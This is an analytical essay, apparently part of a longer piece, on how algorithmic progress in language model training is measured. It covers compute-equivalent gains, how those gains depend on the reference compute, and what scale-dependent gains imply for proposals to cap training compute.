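The separate gains would multiply to about 44×, three times the joint gain. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each design to one for each collection explains 88% of the variation in scores. They tested this on all 49 combinations, with one run each at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs. But effects that add in benchmark scores multiply in compute only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The joint gain is more relevant to compute, and it suggests that better designs and better text partly substitute for each other.

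Two results went against the trend. The recipe of NeoX, an open model that followed GPT-3, outperformed GPT-2's at smaller budgets but did worse at 10^19 FLOPs. Patel and Han suspect benchmark noise, since NeoX had the lower loss on a collection of educational web text.

The other was the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions. It did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of it resembles the everyday English of the benchmarks. Both gains also had to be extrapolated, and training with the GPT-3 recipe was unstable on the Pile. A programming benchmark, for example, might rank the collections differently.

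The error bars come from simulations based on repeated runs, with at least three random seeds for each point on the scaling curves. Patel and Han expect the real uncertainty in the model gains to be larger, because they tuned few settings. OLMo-2 may have had an advantage, since its settings came from its developers' work at this scale. The compute count, 6ND without the embedding parameters, also leaves out the output layer, which slightly exaggerates the gain of any method that reaches the target with a smaller model.

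The data gain may not carry over to large models. Patel and Han argue that small networks have little capacity to spare for poor text, while large ones can learn from almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a long training run would have to repeat many times. However, the old collections would run short at larger budgets too. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOPs needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. A run ten times larger would need about twice what OpenWebText contains.

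### Responses to the data result

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* had already suggested that better data might explain most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues cite Patel and Han's result as a sign that newer datasets could matter more than older ones did. Gundlach and colleagues had based their own estimate on a comparison in which most historical web datasets differed in compute efficiency by at most a factor of three.

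The two projects measure different things, though. Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, told a reader online that they do not claim in their paper that data must fill the gap between the gains they measured and larger published estimates, or that data explains improvements in capability more broadly. The 22,000× they set out to explain concerns prediction loss on standard texts, and text chosen for its educational value may raise benchmark scores far more than it lowers that loss.

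A comment under Patel and Han's post objects that perplexity would have been the better measure. Perplexity would not have worked for comparing text collections, but it is a fair measure for designs trained on the same collection and is less noisy than a benchmark score. Reporting model gains in both perplexity and benchmark scores would make them much easier to compare with the retro transformer's.

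### Why one experiment gives 1.33× and another 3.7×

The two estimates of progress in model design differ in almost every respect:

| | Retro transformer | Yearly designs |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Gundlach and colleagues | Patel and Han |
| Old design | Four parts in the style of 2017 | Full GPT-2 recipe of 2019 |
| New design | The same four parts, modernized | Full OLMo-2 recipe of 2025 |
| Reference compute | About 10^15 FLOPs | 10^19 FLOPs |
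| Context length | 128 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Measure | Loss on web text | Score on ten benchmarks |
| Gain | 1.33×, or 2.7× from individual curves | 3.7× |

The parts overlap less than their labels suggest because GPT-2 already normalized before each step, so the 3.7× excludes the largest single gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. The overlapping parts are rotary encoding, SwiGLU and RMSNorm. Their separate gains multiply to about 1.8×, assuming that rotary encoding has the same advantage over GPT-2's learned positions as over sine and cosine values. The remaining factor of two must come from other changes in the recipe, the different conditions or error.

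Scale could explain part of the difference from Patel and Han's figure. If the small difference in exponents held up to 10^19 FLOPs, the retro transformer's disadvantage would grow from 1.33× to about 1.9×, or from 2.7× to about 3.8×. The 3.8× estimate nearly equals Patel and Han's figure, but the match is partly luck, because the estimate extrapolates to about fifty times the compute of the largest run and the two figures cover different sets of changes. Longer context windows probably also contribute, because rotary encoding makes more difference when tokens can be far apart.

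The choice of measure can matter even more, because a CEG based on loss can differ widely from one based on benchmark scores for the same pair of models. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a model with a different attention formula had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but scored 16 percentage points lower on the benchmarks. Most changes produce a smaller mismatch between the two measures, and the worst cases in that study all altered how attention weighs tokens.

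The results are therefore compatible. Both show a gain in single digits at small scale from about six years of published changes to the transformer. Neither includes mixture-of-experts models or a better split between parameters and data.

### A GPT-2 for $73

A much larger figure, a roughly 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, comes from nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open code for training a small language model cheaply. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Karpathy's numbers for matching GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat takes three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and costs $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took 168 hours on 32 Google TPU v3 chips and cost about $43,000, at $8 per chip-hour.

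This is a ratio of prices, so it reflects cheaper hardware, faster software, better training text and better model design. It halves about every nine months, close to the 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues estimated for algorithms alone, but the similarity means little because their estimate excludes hardware.

Byrnes offers a tentative split:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 6× |
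| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Software optimized for the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better training text | 8× |

The factors multiply to exactly 600 because Byrnes chose them to show that the total is plausible. He says he wrote the post quickly, is not an expert on training language models and did not check the split in detail. Only the first factor has an outside source, Epoch AI's estimate that computation per dollar grows by 30% a year.

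Patel and Han later measured gains of 3.7× from algorithms and 12× from text, which gives some support to Byrnes's individual guesses of 5× and 8×. But Byrnes multiplies his guesses to get 40×, while Patel and Han measured only about 15× when they changed both together. If that held for nanochat, hardware and software would have to account for another 40×, rather than the 15× in the table. The benchmarks and budgets differ, so the measurements cannot simply replace his guesses. Training GPT-2 with its original recipe and text, but on nanochat's chips and software, would show how much of the saving comes from the model and the text.

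## How the measured rate depends on the reference compute

The rate of algorithmic progress calculated from the fitted LSTM and transformer lines depends on the reference compute, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The same two lines therefore give several rates, all arithmetically correct, although people usually quote algorithmic progress as a single rate, such as a percentage a year.

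### One budget, two gains

Gundlach and colleagues put the training budget of a 2023 frontier language model at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs. At that budget, the rounded coefficients of their fitted lines give two different compute-equivalent gains (CEGs).

If the budget belongs to the LSTM, its gap above the irreducible loss of 1.9 is:

g = 39.7 × (1.3 × 10^22)^(−0.067) ≈ 1.31

The transformer reaches the same gap with (86.2/1.31)^(1/0.093), or about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOPs, so the CEG is about 365×.

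If the budget belongs to the transformer, its gap is:

g = 86.2 × (1.3 × 10^22)^(−0.093) ≈ 0.757

An LSTM would need (39.7/0.757)^(1/0.067), or about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOPs, to match it, so the CEG is about 3,600×.

The transformer reaches a loss of 2.66 with this budget and the LSTM only 3.21, and the lines are further apart at the lower loss. The 365× figure is how much less compute a transformer would need to match an LSTM trained on this budget, and the 3,600× figure is how much more an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained on it. Anyone who quotes either figure has to say which model was trained on this budget.

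Gundlach and colleagues define the CEG at the old model's budget, which should give about 365×. But their revised paper gives a total gain of 3,360× for 2023, so they seem to have calculated it at the transformer's budget.

Spreading each gain evenly over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 gives an annual rate:

| Reference compute | CEG | Average gain per year | Time for the required compute to halve |
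|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with 10^17 FLOPs | 14× | 1.27× | 35 months |
| LSTM with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs | 365× | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Transformer with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs | 3,600× | 2.1× | 11 months |

Only the first row is close to the budgets in the experiment.

### How one switch looks like yearly progress

Byrnes illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets. Developers switch to transformers in 2018, then train ever larger ones for seven years without changing the algorithm. Efficiency measured against the LSTM still rises another tenfold, or about 39% a year (the post gives 50%).

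The fitted lines show how fast this apparent progress would be. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training budgets of frontier models grow 4.2× a year. If the transformer's budget grows at that rate and nobody invents anything, its CEG over the LSTM grows each year by a factor of:

4.2^(α_new/α_old − 1) = 4.2^0.39 ≈ 1.75

With the LSTM's budget as the reference, the exponent is 1 − α_old/α_new, or 0.28, and the factor is about 1.5.

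In an observational estimate, this growth can look like a series of new ideas. The main equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to published models makes progress depend only on the calendar year, so it has no term for a method that becomes more useful as budgets grow. A reader commenting on Byrnes's post doubts that this omission misled them. The reader argues that their data include models of many sizes from each year after 2018, so the fit should have found no progress if later models had done no better than earlier ones with the same compute. The reader also concedes that compute and date are strongly correlated in the data, which makes the result very noisy.

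Ho and colleagues tested the alternative by fitting three equations with different kinds of scaling exponent, including exponents that change over time. These typically explained 88% to 91% of the variation in held-out results, about as much as the main equation's 91%. The published models are therefore not enough to determine whether developers kept finding improvements or kept enlarging models that used one big improvement.

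### Rebalancing model size and data

Some gains grow with compute without a simple change of exponent. The clearest case is the gain from dividing compute between model size and data by Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 rule instead of Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule. The later rule is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model Hoffmann and colleagues trained with it.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain without training anything. They assumed that the formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues gives the true loss for any model size and amount of data, then worked out the loss of a model that follows the earlier rule:

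L = 1.69 + 28,738·C^(−0.248) + 20.3·C^(−0.076)

The earlier rule puts most of any extra compute into a larger model, so the second term, for model size, shrinks quickly and the third, for data, shrinks slowly. With the best split, both shrink with an exponent of about 0.154. The CEG is the budget C divided by the compute that a well-balanced model needs to reach the same loss, so the reference compute here is the budget of the badly balanced model. Their formulas give these values:

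| Budget in FLOPs | Parameters under the 2020 rule | Best number of parameters | CEG of rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 9 million | 29 million | 1.5× |
| 10^19 | 270 million | 230 million | 1.0× |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion | 1.8 billion | 1.8× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion | 5.8 billion | 3.7× |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion | 41 billion | 18× |

(The fitted formula favours somewhat smaller models than the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.)

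Near 10^19 FLOPs the two rules choose almost the same model, so the gain vanishes. The earlier rule makes models too small below that budget and too large above it. At very large budgets the data term dominates, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by up to 3.2. An experimenter who tested the two rules only at 10^19 FLOPs would conclude that the choice between them didn't matter. Byrnes thinks researchers took until 2022 to correct the rule partly because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge and finding it took a series of expensive runs.

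The formula probably overstates how much compute the correction saved in practice, because developers did not follow the earlier rule exactly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, using roughly 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. Under the rule, a model with that budget would have over 500 billion parameters and train on only about 100 billion tokens, and the formula gives a CEG of 11×. With the same constants, the gain over GPT-3's actual split is only about 3×. Ho and colleagues also estimated a gain of 2× to 4× for the largest models of their time.

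### Totals and the 22,000× estimate

In the earlier version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 6,930× for 2012 to 2023. They multiplied 725× for replacing LSTMs with transformers that follow the 2020 rule, 3.7× for rebalancing, and 2.6× for gains they treated as scale-invariant. They attributed 89% of the total, on a logarithmic scale, to the first two gains, which grow with compute.

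Rebalancing affects how they divide this total but not its size. They trained their transformers with plenty of data and kept the best loss at each budget, so the measured advantage over the LSTM already included the gain from a good balance. They divided that advantage by 3.7 to get the figure for transformers under the old rule, then multiplied by 3.7 again to account for rebalancing.

The earlier total fell short of the 22,000× that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain by a factor of about 3.2. They suggested that better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations might account for the difference. The revised total of 3,360× falls short by a factor of 6.5.

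Either total looks fairly close to the 22,000×, but the match depends on which model the reference compute is assigned to and how large that compute is. If the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs are the LSTM's training compute, the fitted lines give 365× and leave a factor of 60 unexplained. Epoch AI points out that this budget comes from a trend line through a database of notable AI models. Such a line runs well below the largest training runs of its time. With a transformer budget of 10^25 FLOPs, the same fitted lines give about 47,000×, more than double the 22,000×. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is complete.

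### Testing the extrapolation

The total is very sensitive to the 0.026 difference between the two scaling exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made that difference 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, and when they anchored the lines differently, from 17× to 2.16 million×.

Recalculating with the rounded coefficients and changing only the slope of the LSTM's line gives nearly the same two ranges. They differ because of the anchor, the point where the line stays fixed as its slope changes. The narrower range comes from anchoring the line at about 10^16 FLOPs, and the wider one from keeping A fixed, which anchors it at one FLOP. An anchor near 10^16 FLOPs makes more sense because the line still has to pass close to the measured losses. The narrower range is therefore more useful, though it still spans a factor of 74.

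An LSTM loss that is 0.04 too high at 10^17 FLOPs and correct at 10^16 would be enough to cause a 25% error in the exponent difference. Better shaping or tuning of the LSTM could plausibly lower its loss by more than that at the largest budget. With an LSTM exponent of 0.079, which would match the ratio in the speech experiment, the gain at a transformer budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs would be about 120×.

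The irreducible loss matters less, but more than it did within the measured range. Raising the shared irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2, and redrawing both lines through the same end points, increases the gain at this budget from about 2,200× to about 6,600×. If LSTMs instead have a separate, higher irreducible loss of 3.0, which their measured losses do not rule out, no LSTM would reach the transformer's loss of 2.66, and the CEG would be infinite.

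Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho objects to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, from experiments that used at most 10^18 FLOPs to budgets of up to 10^23. He notes that the way the gain grows with scale might itself change with scale, and would like to see the experiment repeated with more compute. His objection is even stronger for gains calculated at the transformer's budget. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the transformer's line extends nearly five orders of magnitude beyond its largest run, but the LSTM's line has to reach 4.7 × 10^25 FLOPs, almost nine orders of magnitude beyond its largest run.

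Ho still gives the explanation considerable weight, because researchers already had evidence that some architectures scale better than others. But he notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and gains that depend on larger budgets cannot explain that improvement. He thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### The choice of old method

Measuring a rate of progress also requires a reference algorithm, the old method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers with growing budgets, each using a mixture of experts. In this design, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model can then have many more parameters without using much more compute per token. An ordinary transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, is called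 dense.

The efficiency of this series grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. It does not grow when measured against dense transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that a mixture of experts saves a factor of 2 at every budget. The growth rate varies when the reference is transformers that follow the 2020 rule, because the gain from rebalancing first shrinks and then grows.

Each rate describes the same models. The 63% rate measures how quickly the LSTM is falling behind, and the LSTM can keep falling behind indefinitely even if no one improves on current methods. Someone forecasting next year's progress therefore needs a recent baseline. A historian asking what the field has gained since 2012 can reasonably use the LSTM, but should not project that rate into the future.

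The 0% comes from the assumed factor of 2, so it illustrates the measurement problem and is not evidence that progress has stopped. The mixture of experts may be one of the gains that grow.

### Gains that grow, shrink or change the ranking

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from a research organization, cites two papers that find larger gains from a mixture of experts. One estimates a 7× gain over a dense transformer at 10^22 FLOPs, and the other estimates 20× at only 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but both papers find that the gain increases with compute. If that is right, the efficiency of the series would rise even relative to dense transformers, and the share of progress that depends on scale would be larger than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

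Other gains shrink with scale. Forethought also cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that removing low-quality text helps at small budgets but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter. Patel and Han had suspected something similar about their data gain, and Wen and colleagues found that newer optimizers had less of an advantage in larger models. Extrapolating from a small experiment can therefore overstate progress as well as understate it.

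When the curves of two methods cross, the better choice depends on the budget. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tay and colleagues in which the ranking of architectures changed with size. A CEG can be below 1 at one budget and above 1 at another without any measurement error, as the speech experiment with LSTMs also showed.

This makes promising methods hard to recognize. Gundlach and colleagues note that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM looked modest at 10^15 FLOPs, and that some useful methods might do worse than older ones at small scale. Conversely, Alex Paino, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI, says that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

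The benefit of training after the initial phase may also depend on scale, although nobody has measured a CEG curve for it. One important method gives a model problems with checkable answers and reinforces the attempts that succeed. Forethought argues that this works badly in small models, because a model has to succeed sometimes before there is anything to reinforce. It considers the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. Such training also follows several earlier stages, so an experimenter would have to control many more choices than when comparing two architectures.

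### Progress with compute held fixed

Holding compute fixed removes the growth in the measured gain that comes from larger budgets. Forethought takes two figures for 2017 to 2025 from the earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. With budgets growing as they did historically, the total gain over the LSTM was 21,400×, or a doubling of efficiency about every 7 months. With the budget held at 10^18 FLOPs, the gain was 155×, or a doubling about every 13 months.

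The earlier version of the paper gives a gain of only 20× at 10^18 FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with the 32× that hardware would gain in ten years under Moore's law, and conclude that algorithms improved less than hardware at this scale. The two figures may again differ in their reference. At 10^18 FLOPs, the revised lines give 26× if the budget is the LSTM's and 91× if it is the transformer's, or about 180× with another factor of 2 for a mixture of experts. Whether algorithms improved more than hardware therefore depends on which model's budget is used.

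Even the 155× figure is a poor measure of steady progress, because almost all of it comes from replacing the LSTM. The remaining gains in this accounting are roughly 1.33× from modern transformer parts and 2× from a mixture of experts. Together they give about 2.7× over eight years, or one doubling in almost six years. This underestimates total progress because it leaves out better training text and many newer methods. Patel and Han's experiment, which had no LSTM and a fixed budget of 10^19 FLOPs, found gains of 1.24× a year from model design and 1.57× a year when the text improved as well.

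### Consequences for limits on compute

These differences matter for proposals to limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOPs. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, so a fixed cap would soon permit much more capable systems. Partly for that reason, the agreement would also restrict research on algorithms, which the proposal acknowledges would be controversial.

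If most past gains depended on growing budgets, progress under a cap should be slower than 3× a year, which weakens the case for restricting research. Over five years, 3× a year compounds to 243×, and 1.57× a year to about 10×. Nobody has measured the relevant rate, which is the yearly improvement over current methods at a budget of 10^24 FLOPs. Patel and Han's largest budget was 100,000 times smaller.

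A second kind of proposal would let training runs keep growing while slowing research on algorithms. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, which proposes increasing training runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOPs by 2035. Forethought expects such a policy to work less well if the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Larger compute budgets make a better method easier to notice, since even a poor implementation of a transformer would now clearly beat an LSTM. They may also make entirely new methods worthwhile.

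The same evidence bears on whether progress could accelerate without more compute, if AI systems took over AI research and kept improving their own software. It supports two opposite readings:

- Progress at fixed compute was slower in the past than researchers thought, so it will probably be slower in the future too. Gundlach and colleagues likewise expect limits on energy, chips or regulation to slow algorithmic progress along with compute.
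- Past progress is a poor guide, because each level of compute may have its own set of useful methods. Researchers confined to budgets of 10^32 FLOPs might find many improvements that do not work at 10^27.

Forethought leaves the choice between them open. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, leans towards the first. He notes that existing models of such an acceleration include research effort, and sometimes the compute for experiments, but not the growth of training runs as a source of progress. He now considers an acceleration less likely than he once did, but doesn't rule it out, because automated researchers might find methods that scale unusually well or improve training data without larger runs. His best guess for current software progress, including data and later training stages, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Taken alone, that high rate would make an acceleration more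 likely.

More data support the first reading, but they come mainly from one architectural switch and a long extrapolation. They are enough to reject 3× a year as a safe assumption for fixed compute, but not to establish another rate.

Limits on compute also affect developers unequally. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if gains grow with the compute budget, a new architecture helps the largest developers most and can widen their lead.

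### How to report a rate

The most informative report plots the CEG against compute, with a solid line where both methods have data and a dashed line beyond that range. The axis label should identify which method's budget is shown. A single number is best reported at the budget where the two methods' measured ranges come closest, and any extrapolated figure needs an uncertainty range that accounts for errors in the exponents.

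A report that gives an annual rate should state the baseline and whether the compute budget stayed fixed or grew. If the budget grew, the report should also give the rate at a fixed budget, so that readers can see how much of the progress came from new methods.

For the LSTM experiment, a short report could read: "A modern transformer needs about 14 times less compute to match a one-layer LSTM trained on 10^17 FLOPs. Extending the fitted lines to a transformer trained on 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs gives a ratio of about 3,600×, or roughly 500× to 40,000× if the difference between the exponents is off by a quarter."
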